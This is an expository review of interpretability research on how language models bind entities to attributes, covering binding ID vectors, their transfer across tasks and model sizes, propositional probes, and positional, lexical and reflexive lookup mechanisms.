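In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) repeated the exchange in small models they trained from scratch. Their inputs follow the pattern "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the right continuation is "tall", but use arbitrary tokens instead of words. In a transformer with the GPT-2 Small architecture, exchanging the label vectors flipped the answer every time.

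How often the exchange flipped the answer depended on the training data. It flipped 23 per cent of answers with a vocabulary of only five tokens, and all or nearly all with larger vocabularies. When each token always played the same role in training, it flipped 44 per cent. A model can probably learn the possible combinations of five tokens one by one, but with thousands of tokens it gains more from a label that works for all of them. This fits the efficiency argument for pointers quite well, at least for artificial lists.

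Li and Webb also got a 100 per cent flip rate from a plain feed-forward network, which has no attention. Labels of this kind therefore don't require an attention head that matches queries to keys. How the feed-forward network uses them is an open question.

### Distances between labels

Feng and Steinhardt tested whether the labels 0, 1 and 2 are three separate vectors or whether vectors between them are also valid labels. They used LLaMA-13B, a smaller model that takes less compute to run, again with two pairs per text. First they subtracted Δ_E(1) and Δ_A(1) from the second pair, which gave both pairs label 0 and reduced accuracy to chance. Then they added a new vector to each pair and checked whether accuracy recovered.

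They built the new vectors from the differences between three labels, which they had estimated on texts with three pairs:

h(η, ν) = η Δ(1) + ν Δ(2)

The entity and attribute in a pair share the same η and ν, but each has its own version of Δ. The point (0, 0) is label 0, (1, 0) is label 1 and (0, 1) is label 2, so (0.5, 0) lies halfway between labels 0 and 1.

When the two pairs had nearly the same coordinates, the model was right about half the time. When they were far apart, accuracy was consistently high, even for points between the original labels, points beyond them, and points with negative coefficients. So the labels seem to work as positions in a space, and any two will do if they are far enough apart. Feng and Steinhardt speculate that some attention heads compare binding vectors, since the product of a query and a key can measure closeness.

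This suggests a limit on how many pairs a model can keep apart. If labels have to be at least a distance δ from one another, and all of them lie within a distance R of some centre, then a space of d dimensions has room for at most

(1 + 2R/δ)^d

labels. With R = 2δ that makes 5 labels in one dimension, 25 in two, and nearly 10 million in ten. The number depends enormously on d, and the experiment says little about d, because Feng and Steinhardt chose to look at a two-dimensional slice. Nor does it show how far apart a model places the labels when it reads a list of ten people. They never gave the model more than three pairs in these experiments, so the geometry is a reason to expect a limit and doesn't provide an estimate of it.

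Some evidence suggests that the labels occupy rather few dimensions. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that for lists of seven boxes and their contents, the middle layers of Llama 2 7B represented the order of the boxes mainly along one direction. Shifting the first box's representation along this direction in equal steps moved the model's answer down the list, sometimes repeating or skipping an item, as one might expect if each label covers a stretch of a line.

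Crowding may still not cause the mistakes models make in practice. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested whether the overlap between entity vectors helps predict which questions a model gets wrong. Once they controlled for the pair's place in the list, the overlap added almost nothing in any of seven models. This is only an indirect test, because their vectors contain the names as well as any labels. According to *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), lookup by order weakens in the middle of longer lists, where two other mechanisms take over.

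### Label 0 as a "first entity" marker

There is good evidence that label 0 is a generic marker for the first entity. The vector that separates it from label 1 comes from an average over many names, and it works on texts that pair people and countries differently. Feng and Steinhardt also report that binding vectors often transfer between tasks. Changing the label also changes the model's answer. The mark on France, b_A(0), is similar to the "owned by first entity" mark that the pointer hypothesis requires on Tim's hammer.

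However, the model's answer doesn't seem to depend on whether Alice has the label for "first". In the test that exchanged both sets of labels, she had label 1, and the model still got her city right in 97 per cent of cases because her label matched her country's. For this task, then, label 0 works as an arbitrary tag shared by a person and their country, even if the model assigns the labels in order. The capitals task doesn't include questions such as "Who was mentioned first?", which would test whether the label also means "first" to the model.

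The model may also have no vector for label 0. Feng and Steinhardt's experiments recover only the differences between labels, such as the change that turns "first" into "second", so they are compatible with a model that leaves the first pair unmarked and adds a vector to the second. An SAE latent that fires on the first entity would be evidence that the model does mark it, so SAE results could complement these experiments.

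It is also uncertain what the label counts. Dai and colleagues point out that when each entity has one attribute, the label of a pair and its place in the list are interchangeable. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes the labels as order labels, which record whether a token is the first or second of its type, such as the first character or the first object. Feng and Steinhardt's variations show that the labeled item need not be a person. One uses texts like "Carol from Italy likes arts. Carol from Japan likes hunting." and asks what Carol from Italy likes. Swapping the countries' labels reversed the answers as completely as in the capitals task. Both statements use the same name, and the labels on the countries distinguish them.

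The same variation is evidence against a simple reading of "first entity", in which the model numbers the characters of a story as they appear. It fits at least as well with a model that numbers statements, or whichever words it needs to distinguish. Another of Feng and Steinhardt's tasks names both people before either country, as in "Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively". The label hypothesis's predictions held there too, so the model doesn't just give one label to everything in the same sentence.

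Binding vectors differ from a first-entity latent mainly in how researchers find them. Training an SAE requires no labelled texts, but Feng and Steinhardt could compute binding vectors only because they wrote the texts and knew which person came first. A binding vector also has no threshold above which it counts as active. Researchers can't use the method to tell whether the model uses the same vector for Tim in a story from TinyStories.

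Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, used text somewhat closer to ordinary writing. They gave Tulu-2-13B, a 40-layer chat model, short texts stating the country, job and favourite food of two people. Simple probes identify the names, countries, jobs and foods at each token. The method then compares activations within a binding subspace, a set of directions in which an entity and its own attributes have similar activations, and assigns each attribute to the most similar name.

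Feng and colleagues trained the probes only on template sentences, then had GPT-3.5 rewrite the texts as short stories and translate them into Spanish. The method's score on these stories came within 10 per cent of the score they got by prompting for the facts. The score is the Jaccard index, which is the number of facts in both the recovered list and the true one, divided by the number in either. This is good evidence that binding information isn't limited to sentences in a fixed format. But every story was still about exactly two people, with one fact of each kind, which is much simpler than a text with a changing cast.

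A more direct comparison would be to estimate Δ_E(1) in TinyModel from many short stories that introduce two characters, and check whether it points from the "first entity" latent's direction towards the "second entity" latent's. If it does, the two lines of research have probably found the same marker. If the directions are unrelated, the latents may track something about the characters that the model doesn't use to match them with their belongings.

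## Whether binding vectors carry over between tasks and improve with model size

Binding vectors from the capitals task might work only in lists of people and countries. If they are generic labels, vectors from a text about coloured shapes should also help a model work out where Alice lives. Feng and Steinhardt tested this in LLaMA-30B with vectors from five tasks. Each text had three pairs, so random guessing among the three answers would be right a third of the time.

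With shapes as the source and capitals as the target, the test goes like this:

1. Estimate from many shapes texts how the second and third labels differ from the first, separately for entities and attributes.
2. In a capitals text, subtract the capitals task's own label differences from the second and third pairs. All three pairs now have the same label, and the model can do little better than guess.
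3. Add the differences from the shapes task in the same places.
4. Ask where each person lives.

For the person in pair k, steps 2 and 3 change the activation Z to

Z − Δ_E(k, capitals) + Δ_E(k, shapes)

and the countries get the same treatment with Δ_A. There are two controls, one that adds nothing in step 3 and one that adds vectors in random directions.

| Source of the vectors | Example of the source text | Accuracy on capitals | Mean log probability |
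|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | "Alice lives in the capital city of France." | 0.88 | −1.01 |
| Parallel | "Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively." | 0.87 | −1.07 |
| Fruits | "Alice likes eating the apple." | 0.80 | −1.21 |
| Shapes | "The square is green." | 0.71 | −1.18 |
| Bios | "About Alice:", then a one-sentence biography | 0.47 | −1.64 |
| Zero vectors | (control) | 0.30 | −1.86 |
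| Random vectors | (control) | 0.31 | −2.15 |

When the vectors come from the capitals task itself, step 3 should restore what step 2 removed, so 0.88 is probably close to the model's normal accuracy on three pairs. If 0.30 counts as no recovery and 0.88 as full recovery, vectors from the parallel task recover 98% of the lost accuracy, those from fruits 86%, shapes 71% and bios 29%.

The log probabilities are for the right answer among all tokens the model could produce, without the correction for position. A mean of −1.01 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.36, and −1.86 to about 0.16. Shapes does slightly better than fruits on this measure but worse on accuracy, so their ranking is uncertain. The right answer is less probable with random vectors than with no added vectors, which suggests that random vectors disturb the model a little without helping it choose the right answer.

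The shapes result is the most informative. Shapes has no words in common with the capitals task, whereas parallel uses the same names and countries and fruits uses the same names. In shapes, the question names a colour and asks for the shape, so the colour is the entity, and it comes after its attribute in the sentence. The labels therefore don't seem to depend on the entity coming first.

The Bios result is harder to interpret because Feng and Steinhardt didn't expect attribute vectors to work for whole biographies. The test replaces the labels on both people and countries, so the score of 0.47 doesn't show whether the entity vectors alone would carry over.

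Good transfer also doesn't require two tasks to use identical labels. After step 2, new labels only have to match within each pair and differ between pairs, and the experiments on distances between labels found many vectors that satisfy this. So the table is good evidence for a shared space of labels, as Feng and Steinhardt suggest, but weaker evidence that "second" is the same vector in both tasks. A more decisive test would cross the labels, giving the people labels from the shapes task while the countries keep their own. Capitals was also the only target, so the experiment doesn't show whether capitals vectors would work in a text about shapes.

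### The comparison across model sizes

Feng and Steinhardt found that binding vectors become more reliable in larger models when vectors from the capitals task are used on texts from that same task. They measured transfer between tasks only in LLaMA-30B, so their results don't show whether transfer improves with model size.

The size comparison covers models from the Pythia and LLaMA families up to LLaMA-30B. Feng and Steinhardt left out LLaMA-65B because it required too much compute. The test again uses three pairs, and this time the intervention rotates the labels, so Alice gets Bob's label, Bob gets Carol's and Carol gets Alice's. A model that uses the labels to match people with cities should then name Bob's city when asked about Alice.

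The score is the share of answers that follow the rotation, after the correction for position, so a high score means that the intervention worked. If the intervention had no effect, an accurate model would score close to zero, because every label moves. A model that had lost the links altogether would score about a third. Feng and Steinhardt rotated the people's labels and the countries' labels in separate runs, averaged over both directions of rotation, and also measured accuracy with no intervention.

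The paper reports that the interventions became more effective with model size and that only the larger models had binding IDs. It shows the results in a chart but doesn't fit a curve or name the size at which the effect appears, saying only "sufficiently large". The results therefore support a general upward trend in two model families, but they don't establish a threshold or a steady rate of improvement.

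Feng and Steinhardt take the trend as a sign that larger models can have more structured and interpretable representations, contrary to the common intuition that larger models are harder to understand. This is plausible, but larger models are also better at the task, and that alone could produce some of the trend.

### Separating the labels from the task

A small model that often names the wrong city without any intervention will also often fail to name the rotated city, even if the intervention moves its labels perfectly. The capitals task makes this worse because the model also has to know each country's capital. A small model might link Bob to Thailand and still not produce Bangkok.

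A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Let c be the accuracy without intervention, s the share of answers that follow the rotation, and f the share of cases in which the intervention really moves the label. Assume that in the other cases the label stays where it was, and that the model's ordinary mistakes fall equally on the two wrong cities. Then

s = f · c + (1 − f) · (1 − c)/2

If f is 0.8 in both a small model with c = 0.5 and a large one with c = 0.9, the scores are 0.45 and 0.73. On a chart this would look like a big improvement in the labels, although they are equally good in both models. Solving for f removes the difference:

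f = (2s + c − 1) / (3c − 1)

If a failed intervention instead leaves the model guessing among the three cities, the right formula is f = (s − 1/3) / (c − 1/3). Choosing between the two formulas requires knowing how often the model still gives its original answer after the intervention. Neither formula works when c is close to 1/3, because a model that can't do the task provides no evidence about its labels.

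Feng and Steinhardt's harder question about favourite colours illustrates the problem. After they swapped both sets of labels, LLaMA-65B scored much lower on this question than LLaMA-30B did on capitals, but it scored nearly as low without any intervention.

The size chart includes accuracy without intervention, so a reader can compare it by eye with accuracy under intervention, but Feng and Steinhardt don't report a normalised score. Another solution would be to count only the questions a model gets right before the intervention. Repeating the comparison on the fruits task would also help, because that task only requires the model to copy a word from the text. Running the whole transfer test at every model size, with the same correction, would show whether transfer itself improves with size.

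But interventions don't always give cleaner results in more accurate models. Li and Webb also trained small transformers to continue patterns of the form ABA or ABB with new tokens, and estimated a vector for the difference between the two patterns. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, the models reached 95 per cent accuracy, but exchanging this vector flipped only about 5 per cent of their answers. Training on ten patterns instead of two raised the flip rate to 95 per cent. With two patterns, the rate also rose sharply when training continued long after the models had solved the task.

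So a model can do well without the kind of marker researchers are looking for and acquire it later. If normalised fidelity did rise in Pythia and LLaMA, this would be a real finding about how the models solve the task, but size may not be the cause. Li and Webb's exchange of binding labels always worked in a feed-forward network with about 35 million parameters, half as many as the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. The network's task was far narrower than ordinary text, but the result is strong evidence that binding labels don't need billions of parameters. Larger pretrained models might have clearer labels partly because they learn more from the same text.

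### Direct binding

The film-review task is an exception, because the model joined each letter and its option in one place instead of using labels. Feng and Steinhardt call this direct binding. The activations at the letter no longer affect the answer, and there is no separate label to exchange, so vectors from the capitals task should have no effect.

The options came before the review, so the model had to link each letter to its option before processing the text it would classify. LLaMA-30B couldn't do the task in this unusual order, which is why the experiment used Tulu-13B. The exception therefore differs from the main experiments in both task and model, and either could be responsible. Chat fine-tuning alone probably doesn't explain it, because the related chat model Tulu-2-13B does have binding vectors.

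Direct binding is another reason to be careful with the size comparison. A small model that used direct binding for the capitals task could answer every question correctly and still score badly when researchers swap its labels. Its low fidelity would then mean that it binds in another way.

### Propositional probes

Feng and colleagues' propositional probes for Tulu-2-13B (June 2024) provide a second test of transfer, from fixed sentences to stories and translations. The method needs both probes that recognise words and a binding subspace to match each attribute to a person.

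Feng and colleagues could have found this subspace by fitting it to labelled examples, but it might then have captured only the labels in those examples. They looked instead for any pair of directions that the model itself treats as a match:

1. Take a text such as "John lives in Spain. Mary lives in Singapore." Move the labels of both people to the midpoint between them, and do the same for the countries. The model can now only guess.
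2. Add a small vector x to John's activation and subtract it from Mary's. Add y to Spain's and subtract it from Singapore's.
3. Measure F(x, y), the average probability of the right country over questions about both people. It starts at 0.5 and rises if x and y match as labels.
4. Compute the matrix of second derivatives H = ∂²F/∂x∂y, which records how strongly each direction for people matches each direction for countries.

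The subspace consists of the 50 strongest directions out of 5,120. It came only from sentences about names and countries, but it also paired people with their foods and jobs. This transfer to new kinds of attribute is separate from the transfer to new wording. The method recovered all six facts in 97 per cent of texts made from the template sentences.

The table compares the probes with simply asking the model for each fact.

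| Text | Probes, all six facts right | Probes, Jaccard index | Asking, all six facts right | Asking, Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| English story | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Spanish translation | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.78 |

A text fails if any one of its six facts is wrong, so the drop from 0.97 to 0.55 can come from a much smaller drop in accuracy on each fact. Getting each fact right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would give a score of only 0.53.

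Much of the loss also seems to come from recognising words rather than from binding. In the Spanish texts, the food probe found the right pair of foods only 58 per cent of the time. Multiplying the accuracies of the four word probes gives about 0.68 for the English stories and 0.35 for the Spanish ones. If the probes' errors are independent, these are roughly the best scores the method could reach even with perfect binding. The actual scores are around four-fifths of that limit for English and three-quarters for Spanish.

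The binding subspace is still essential. When Feng and colleagues replaced it with a random 50-dimensional subspace, the Jaccard index on the template fell to 0.33. A method that recognises every word but assigns half the facts to the wrong person would get the same score, because its output and the correct answer would share three of nine distinct facts. They also used gradient descent to fit a 50-dimensional subspace that would exchange two people's labels, but it reached only 0.35.

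Other experiments tested how generic the labels are. When a text went on to use "the former" and "the latter", each phrase had the same binding vector as the person it referred to, whichever phrase came first. Inserting phrases such as "a dedicated advocate who cultivates rare plants" between a name and its country didn't reduce accuracy. Putting names and countries in an unusual order sometimes did, but it also made the model's own answers less reliable.

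The method worked less well with three people. The subspace came from texts with two people, but exchanging its contents between the second and third person still swapped their countries. The similarity score that the probes rely on didn't clearly separate these two people, though. Feng and colleagues think that some of the 50 directions may contain noise, and warn that the method may be too noisy for more than two entities. They didn't compare models of different sizes, so the probes are evidence about transfer but not about whether it improves with size.

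### Newer model families

No published work seems to have repeated the transfer test or the size comparison on newer model families. The closest work on transfer is *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, in which Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) studied Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on longer texts that give each entity several attributes, such as a birthplace and a current home. They found a small subspace in the middle layers that represents which entity an attribute belongs to and which relation connects them, with entities and relations each numbered in order of introduction. Moving activations within this subspace changed the models' answers in the expected way.

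Dai and colleagues then tested whether a projection that extracts these numbers in one domain, such as cities, also works in another, and got uneven results. The results improved when they first shifted the activations by the average difference between the two domains, which suggests that the numbers are arranged similarly in both domains but in different parts of activation space. But they computed a separate shift for each combination of entity and relation number. This moves the average of every group onto its counterpart in the other domain, so the method itself produces some of the improvement.

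Transfer to natural text was also limited. On a standard dataset of real documents with labelled relations, the projection recovered the numbers more accurately when a document resembled the training examples. These results are less encouraging than those on GPT-3.5's short stories, although real documents are a much harder test.

*Mixing Mechanisms* covers more tasks and found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B across ten binding tasks that differ in subject and sentence structure. This makes it less likely that binding by order is specific to the older LLaMA and Pythia models. But the experiments swapped activations between texts of the same task, so they don't show whether a vector from one task would work in another. The two models also come from different families, so any difference between them could have causes other than size.

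## Looking up an entity by its order, by its name or by a direct pointer

The labels that link Alice to France and Bob to Thailand could be arbitrary tags or steps on a scale from the first item in a list to the last. The boxes experiment by Dai and colleagues is good evidence for a scale, because the method that found it had no information about order.

Researchers gave Llama 2 7B 1,000 texts like "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", each with seven boxes and an unfinished last sentence such as "Box Z contains the". They collected the residual stream at the box's letter in that sentence and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In middle layers such as layer 8, the boxes lined up along the top direction in the order they were listed, regardless of their letters.

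Moving the first box's representation along this direction changes the model's answer. In a text that listed coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat, moving it one to six steps gave the answers stone, map, map, string, watch and meat. These follow the order of the list, except that the third step gave map again instead of coat.

The same direction also appears in Llama 3 8B, Qwen1.5-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Float-7B, a model fine-tuned on code. These models are all about the same size, so comparing them can't show whether size matters. Dai and colleagues suggest that training on code may strengthen the direction, because an equal step along it shifted Float-7B's scores about twice as far as Llama 2 7B's. But they also multiplied the whole edit by 5 in Float-7B and by 3 in Llama 2 7B, which could explain much of the difference.

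Dai and colleagues tested whether a direction like this tracks a box's order in the list or the number of tokens before it. They put filler such as "I will find out that" in front of the list, which shifts every box to a later token position without changing its order. A box's value on the direction correlated strongly with its order and almost not at all with the length of the filler. They also inserted a long run of "ah, ah" after the first pair, which put the second item much further away in the text, and the same steps still moved the answer down the list.

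In another control, the texts mentioned things and boxes without relating them, as in "I see apple, somewhere else there is Box E". The direction still ordered both almost as reliably as before, so it seems to record order even when there is nothing to bind. A "first entity" feature could come from a general code for order that has no connection to who owns what.

These experiments covered only activations in the last sentence. Dai and colleagues (2026) studied entities with several attributes and edited the activations of attributes in the list itself, such as "Berlin". They moved an attribute's activation across the plane spanned by the directions for entity number and relation number. The plane was divided into cells, one for each combination of entity number and relation number, and the model's answer changed when the activation crossed from one cell to another.

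### Three ways to find the same answer

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger argue that looking up an entity by its order is only one of three ways models find an answer. For example, a model might be given the text "Ann loves pie, Tim loves jam" and asked "What does Tim love?"

- With the positional mechanism, the model works out that the question is about the second statement and retrieves the food from there. "Positional" refers to the place in the list, not to the number of tokens.
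- With the lexical mechanism, the model keeps the name "Tim" and looks for the food that carries this name.
- With the reflexive mechanism, the model has a pointer to the word "jam" itself and follows it.

The reflexive mechanism looks circular, since the model seems to need the answer in order to find it. It makes more sense for the question "Who loves jam?" Attention only looks back, so the activation at "Tim" can't contain "jam", and the model can't search for the name that carries "jam". On Gur-Arieh and colleagues' account it does this instead:

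1. At "Tim", the model creates a pointer to that word.
2. At "jam", attention copies the pointer from "Tim".
3. At the second "jam", in the question, attention finds the first "jam" and picks up the pointer.
4. At the end of the question, the model follows the pointer to "Tim" and copies the name.

To test the third step, Gur-Arieh and colleagues blocked attention from the question's key word to the same word in the list and the token just after it. Doing this in layers 8 to 12 of Gemma 2 2B cut accuracy to 6 per cent on questions that need a pointer. On questions the lexical mechanism can answer, they blocked attention from the key word to all of the list's entities in every layer, and accuracy was still 90 per cent. This also fits the account, because the model can read "Tim" straight from a question about Tim.

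The positional mechanism also has to start from a name, because the question doesn't mention a number. Zhou tracked the state at the end of the prompt through the layers of Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. The state mostly reflected the person in the question in the first layer, the position of the relevant fact in the middle layers, and the answer in later layers. Zhou also replaced the whole state with one from another text whose question was about a different fact, at a layer where similar edits had often changed answers. The models then gave the item in the original text at the position the other question asked about in 81 per cent of cases for Qwen, 72 per cent for Gemma and 51 per cent for Llama.

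### Texts that separate the three mechanisms

In ordinary text all three mechanisms lead to the same answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore built pairs of texts in which they lead to different ones. A pair of this kind could look as follows:

- Original text: "Ann loves pie, Tim loves jam, Pete loves ale, Joe loves tea. What does Joe love?"
- Counterfactual text: "Tim loves pie, Ann loves ale, Pete loves jam, Joe loves tea. What does Ann love?"

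The researchers patch the residual stream at the last token from the counterfactual run into the original one, then see what the model answers.

| Mechanism | What the copied vector contributes | Answer in the original text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | "the second statement" | jam |
| Lexical | "Ann" | pie |
| Reflexive | a pointer to "ale" | ale |
| (No effect) | nothing | tea |

The choice of layer matters because in a late layer the vector already contains the answer "ale", and the model would just repeat it. For each model, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the last layer at which patching doesn't yet carry over the answer itself. In Gemma 2 2B, information about the binding builds up at the last token in layers 16 to 18, and they patched at layer 18.

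This still leaves some doubt about the reflexive mechanism, because a pointer to "ale" and the answer "ale" would produce the same output. A further test used a counterfactual text whose answer, such as "cod", doesn't appear in the original text. Gemma 2 2B didn't answer "cod" at the chosen layer, but it did one layer later, which shows that it can give an answer that isn't in the text. The vector at the chosen layer therefore seems to hold a pointer, which has nothing to refer to if the word is missing.

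The main experiments covered nine instruction-tuned models: Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 with 3, 7, 32 and 72 billion, and Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion. All nine did two of the ten tasks, one about boxes and one about musicians. Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B did all ten, which ranged in topic from chemistry experiments to Python dictionaries. The tasks listed up to 20 groups of entities, and in most tasks each group had three, such as a person, a style of music and an instrument.

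### The middle of the list

In lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism determined nearly all answers when the copied vector pointed to the first or last group, but only about 20 per cent when it pointed to a group in the middle. Many of the other answers came from a nearby group. For example, a vector that pointed to the tenth group might produce an item from the ninth or eleventh. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms were much more precise and determined a large share of the answers for the middle groups.

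The model relied most on the reflexive mechanism when the question asked for the first entity in a group, and on the lexical mechanism when it asked for the last, as one would expect given that tokens can't attend to later ones. For entities in between, it used both.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested every list length from 3 to 20 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Lookup by order stayed reliable at the ends of the list at every length, but became less reliable in the middle as the list grew. They show this in charts and don't give a number for each length. Earlier experiments, including those on binding ID vectors, mostly used two or three pairs, which probably explains why order alone seemed sufficient. Varying the wording from group to group made no visible difference.

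Zhou found a similar curve with a different method. In lists of up to eight facts, adding a vector meant to redirect Qwen2.5-7B to the first fact worked in 82 to 95 per cent of cases. The success rate was lower for facts towards the middle of the list and, in most lists, rose slightly for the last fact.

The blur also affects some changes of state. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports that when a text describes removing an object from one box, Gemma models also lower the scores of objects in other boxes, in a pattern that depends on position. This effect shrank or disappeared when the prompt included two worked examples. The strength of the order code may therefore depend on how researchers present the task, although this result is about removing objects, not simple recall.

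The 20 per cent comes from a test in which the mechanisms point to different answers. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional mechanism point to the same answer as either of the others, Gemma 2 2B consistently gave that answer. A weak positional mechanism in the middle therefore doesn't mean that the model gets the middle wrong.

### A formula for the mixture

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in a simple model of the scores that Gemma 2 2B gives to the items in a list. If the copied vector points to place P by order, L by name and R by pointer, the score of the item at place i is

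Y(i) = w_pos · N(i; P, σ(P)²) + w_lex(L) · [i = L] + w_ref(R) · [i = R]

Each bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive mechanisms each raise the score of a single item. N is a bell curve centred on P, so it also raises the scores of P's neighbours. Its width σ is a quadratic function of P, so the curve can be narrow at the ends of the list and wide in the middle. The researchers fitted σ and the weights to data.

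The data came from 150 patches for each of the 8,000 possible combinations of P, L and R in lists of 20. For each patch, they turned the model's scores for the 20 candidate items into probabilities, then averaged these within each combination. They fitted the formula to 70 per cent of the combinations and tested it on half of the rest.

The abstract describes the result as 95 per cent agreement with the model's next-token distributions. Agreement is measured as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The figure is therefore not the percentage of answers that the formula predicts. The table shows the average scores for the task about musicians.

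| Version of the formula | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 |
| All three, with order pointing to one exact item | 0.85 |
| Order alone, as a bell curve | 0.76 |
| Lexical and reflexive mechanisms only | 0.67 |
| Equal probability for every item | 0.50 |
| Order alone, pointing to one exact item | 0.44 |

A prediction can score 0.95 and still have sizeable errors. For example, if a model gives two items probabilities of 75 and 25 per cent, a prediction of 50 and 50 would score 0.95. The score also covers only the 20 candidate words, and averaging removes differences between individual texts. The result is strong evidence that the formula captures the typical pattern, but weaker evidence that it could predict a particular answer.

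A formula that puts all its probability on the item at place P scores 0.44 when the model gives that item a probability of about 24 per cent. Giving every item equal probability scores higher because the measure penalises misplaced confidence. Replacing the exact place with a bell curve raises the score for order alone from 0.44 to 0.76, more than the other two mechanisms add afterwards. Much of the error in a purely order-based account therefore comes from assuming that the model locates items exactly.

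Qwen2.5-7B gave similar results, with agreement between 0.92 and 0.95 on two tasks. The full formula has only been fitted to these two fairly small models.

### More entities or more text

A list of 20 groups is also longer than a list of five, so results for the middle groups could get worse simply because there is more text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this by padding lists of 3 to 19 groups to the length of a 20-group list, using sentences with no entities to track, such as "this is a known fact". If length were the cause, the padded lists should have given the same results as the list of 20. Instead, they gave nearly the same results as unpadded lists with the same number of groups.

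This is good evidence that the number of entities matters more than length, at least for fairly short texts. Length does matter once the text is long enough. In a second experiment, again with Gemma 2 2B, the researchers put up to 500 tokens of filler between neighbouring groups in the boxes task. The mechanisms hardly changed at first, even when the text became ten times as long. With more filler, the lexical mechanism weakened and the model relied somewhat more on order, although the order mechanism was also becoming less precise.

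With 10,000 tokens of filler, almost no information about order remained for the first half of the list, except for the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long documents. It's a reasonable guess, but real documents differ from these lists in many ways.

### What changes with model size

All nine models, from 2 to 72 billion parameters, showed the same pattern, strong at the ends of the list and weak in the middle. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also report that the positional mechanism became more effective with size in the Qwen family. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) repeated the test on 22 models, using 20 groups per list and pooling answers over all ten tasks and all list positions. Each row of the table lists one family's models from small to large. "No match" covers answers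 that fit none of the three mechanisms and also differ from the original answer.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Answers that follow order (%) | No match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 3, 7, 32, 72 | 27.6, 36.0, 37.9, 46.0 | 36.4, 33.0, 29.1, 21.9 |
| Qwen3 | 1.7, 4, 8, 14 | 22.5, 26.3, 29.3, 30.5 | 43.2, 38.0, 35.4, 30.1 |
| Gemma 2 | 2, 9, 27 | 26.2, 29.1, 33.0 | 31.1, 25.4, 25.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8, 70 | 24.1, 28.8 | 27.4, 28.5 |
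| Gemma 3 | 4, 12, 27 | 22.4, 21.9, 20.9 | 28.5, 17.4, 14.5 |
| Gemma 4 | 2, 4, 12, 31 | 17.1, 17.6, 12.7, 21.2 | 18.8, 13.1, 6.5, 15.0 |

In the first four families, the share of answers that follow order rises with every increase in size. In Qwen2.5, most of this rise matches a fall in answers that fit no mechanism. Since many of those answers are near misses, larger Qwen models may encode order more precisely rather than prefer it more strongly. The table can't confirm this because it doesn't show how far off those answers were.

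Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 don't follow the trend. In Gemma 3 the share for order falls slightly, while the reflexive share grows from 23.7 to 42.5 per cent. Enouen and Galhotra attribute the difference between the two groups to how the models encode position. The first four families use the same rotary position embedding in every layer. Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 use one version in layers that attend only to nearby tokens and another in layers that attend to the whole text. Some other recent models leave it out of certain layers.

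A more controlled comparison supports this explanation. Enouen and Galhotra tested three designs of the same size (665 million parameters) with the same training settings. On the boxes task, removing position information from the layers that see the whole text lowered the share of answers that follow order from 17.6 to 10.0 per cent. Restricting half of the layers to nearby tokens without removing position information had no such effect.

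This change also made the models worse at looking up a single value. When a text contained four keys with no words in common, the standard design found the right value for a given key in 97.0 per cent of cases and the modified one in 88.2 per cent. When the keys shared two of their four words, the scores were 84.6 and 57.4 per cent. But the modified design was far better at tasks that require several values at once.

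In the same models, an order code can also be readable without having much influence on the answer. In the standard design, a linear probe identified an item's place among 20 with 94.8 per cent accuracy. Even if all the mistakes fell on the ten middle places, accuracy there would be about 90 per cent. Yet 56.6 per cent of answers followed the name, while 17.6 per cent followed the order.

The amount of training also matters. Zhou tested ten publicly released checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, saved at different stages of training. After 5 billion tokens, the difference between the model's state for a question about Alice and its state for one about Bob was the same whichever person's fact came first in the text. By 42 billion tokens, the difference reversed when the facts swapped places, so the model had started to represent the question by order. It still answered only half of the questions correctly.

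These results don't measure how many entities a model can handle. The comparison across model sizes always used 20 groups, and greater reliance on order could accompany better recall, worse recall or no change.

### Why the first entity may stand out

A sharp "first entity" marker could be an edge effect, where the first position is easy to recognise because it lies at one end of an ordered series. Such a marker therefore doesn't require a feature dedicated to first entities.

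Suppose a model represents the places in a list as points spaced d apart on a line, reads them with random noise of standard deviation σ, and picks the nearest point. Noise can cause a mistake in only one direction for the first place, which has one neighbour, but in either direction for a middle place, which has two. If d is twice σ, the model identifies the first place correctly 84 per cent of the time and a middle place 68 per cent of the time, even though it represents both in the same way.

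Zhou found that the distances between neighbouring places shrink along the list, so later places crowd together. With equal spacing, the last place would be as easy as the first. If the distance around a middle place is only half as large as in the example, accuracy there drops from 68 to 38 per cent. The distance from a place to its nearest neighbour also accounted for 82 per cent of the variation within models in how often Zhou's vectors could redirect a model to that place.

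This could explain why a sparse autoencoder would find a clean latent for the first entity but not for the seventh. The first place is far from the others, so one latent can detect it while rarely firing on the others. A latent for the seventh place would tend to fire on the sixth and eighth too. Nobody seems to have tested this, and it may matter little in TinyModel, whose stories usually have only a few characters.

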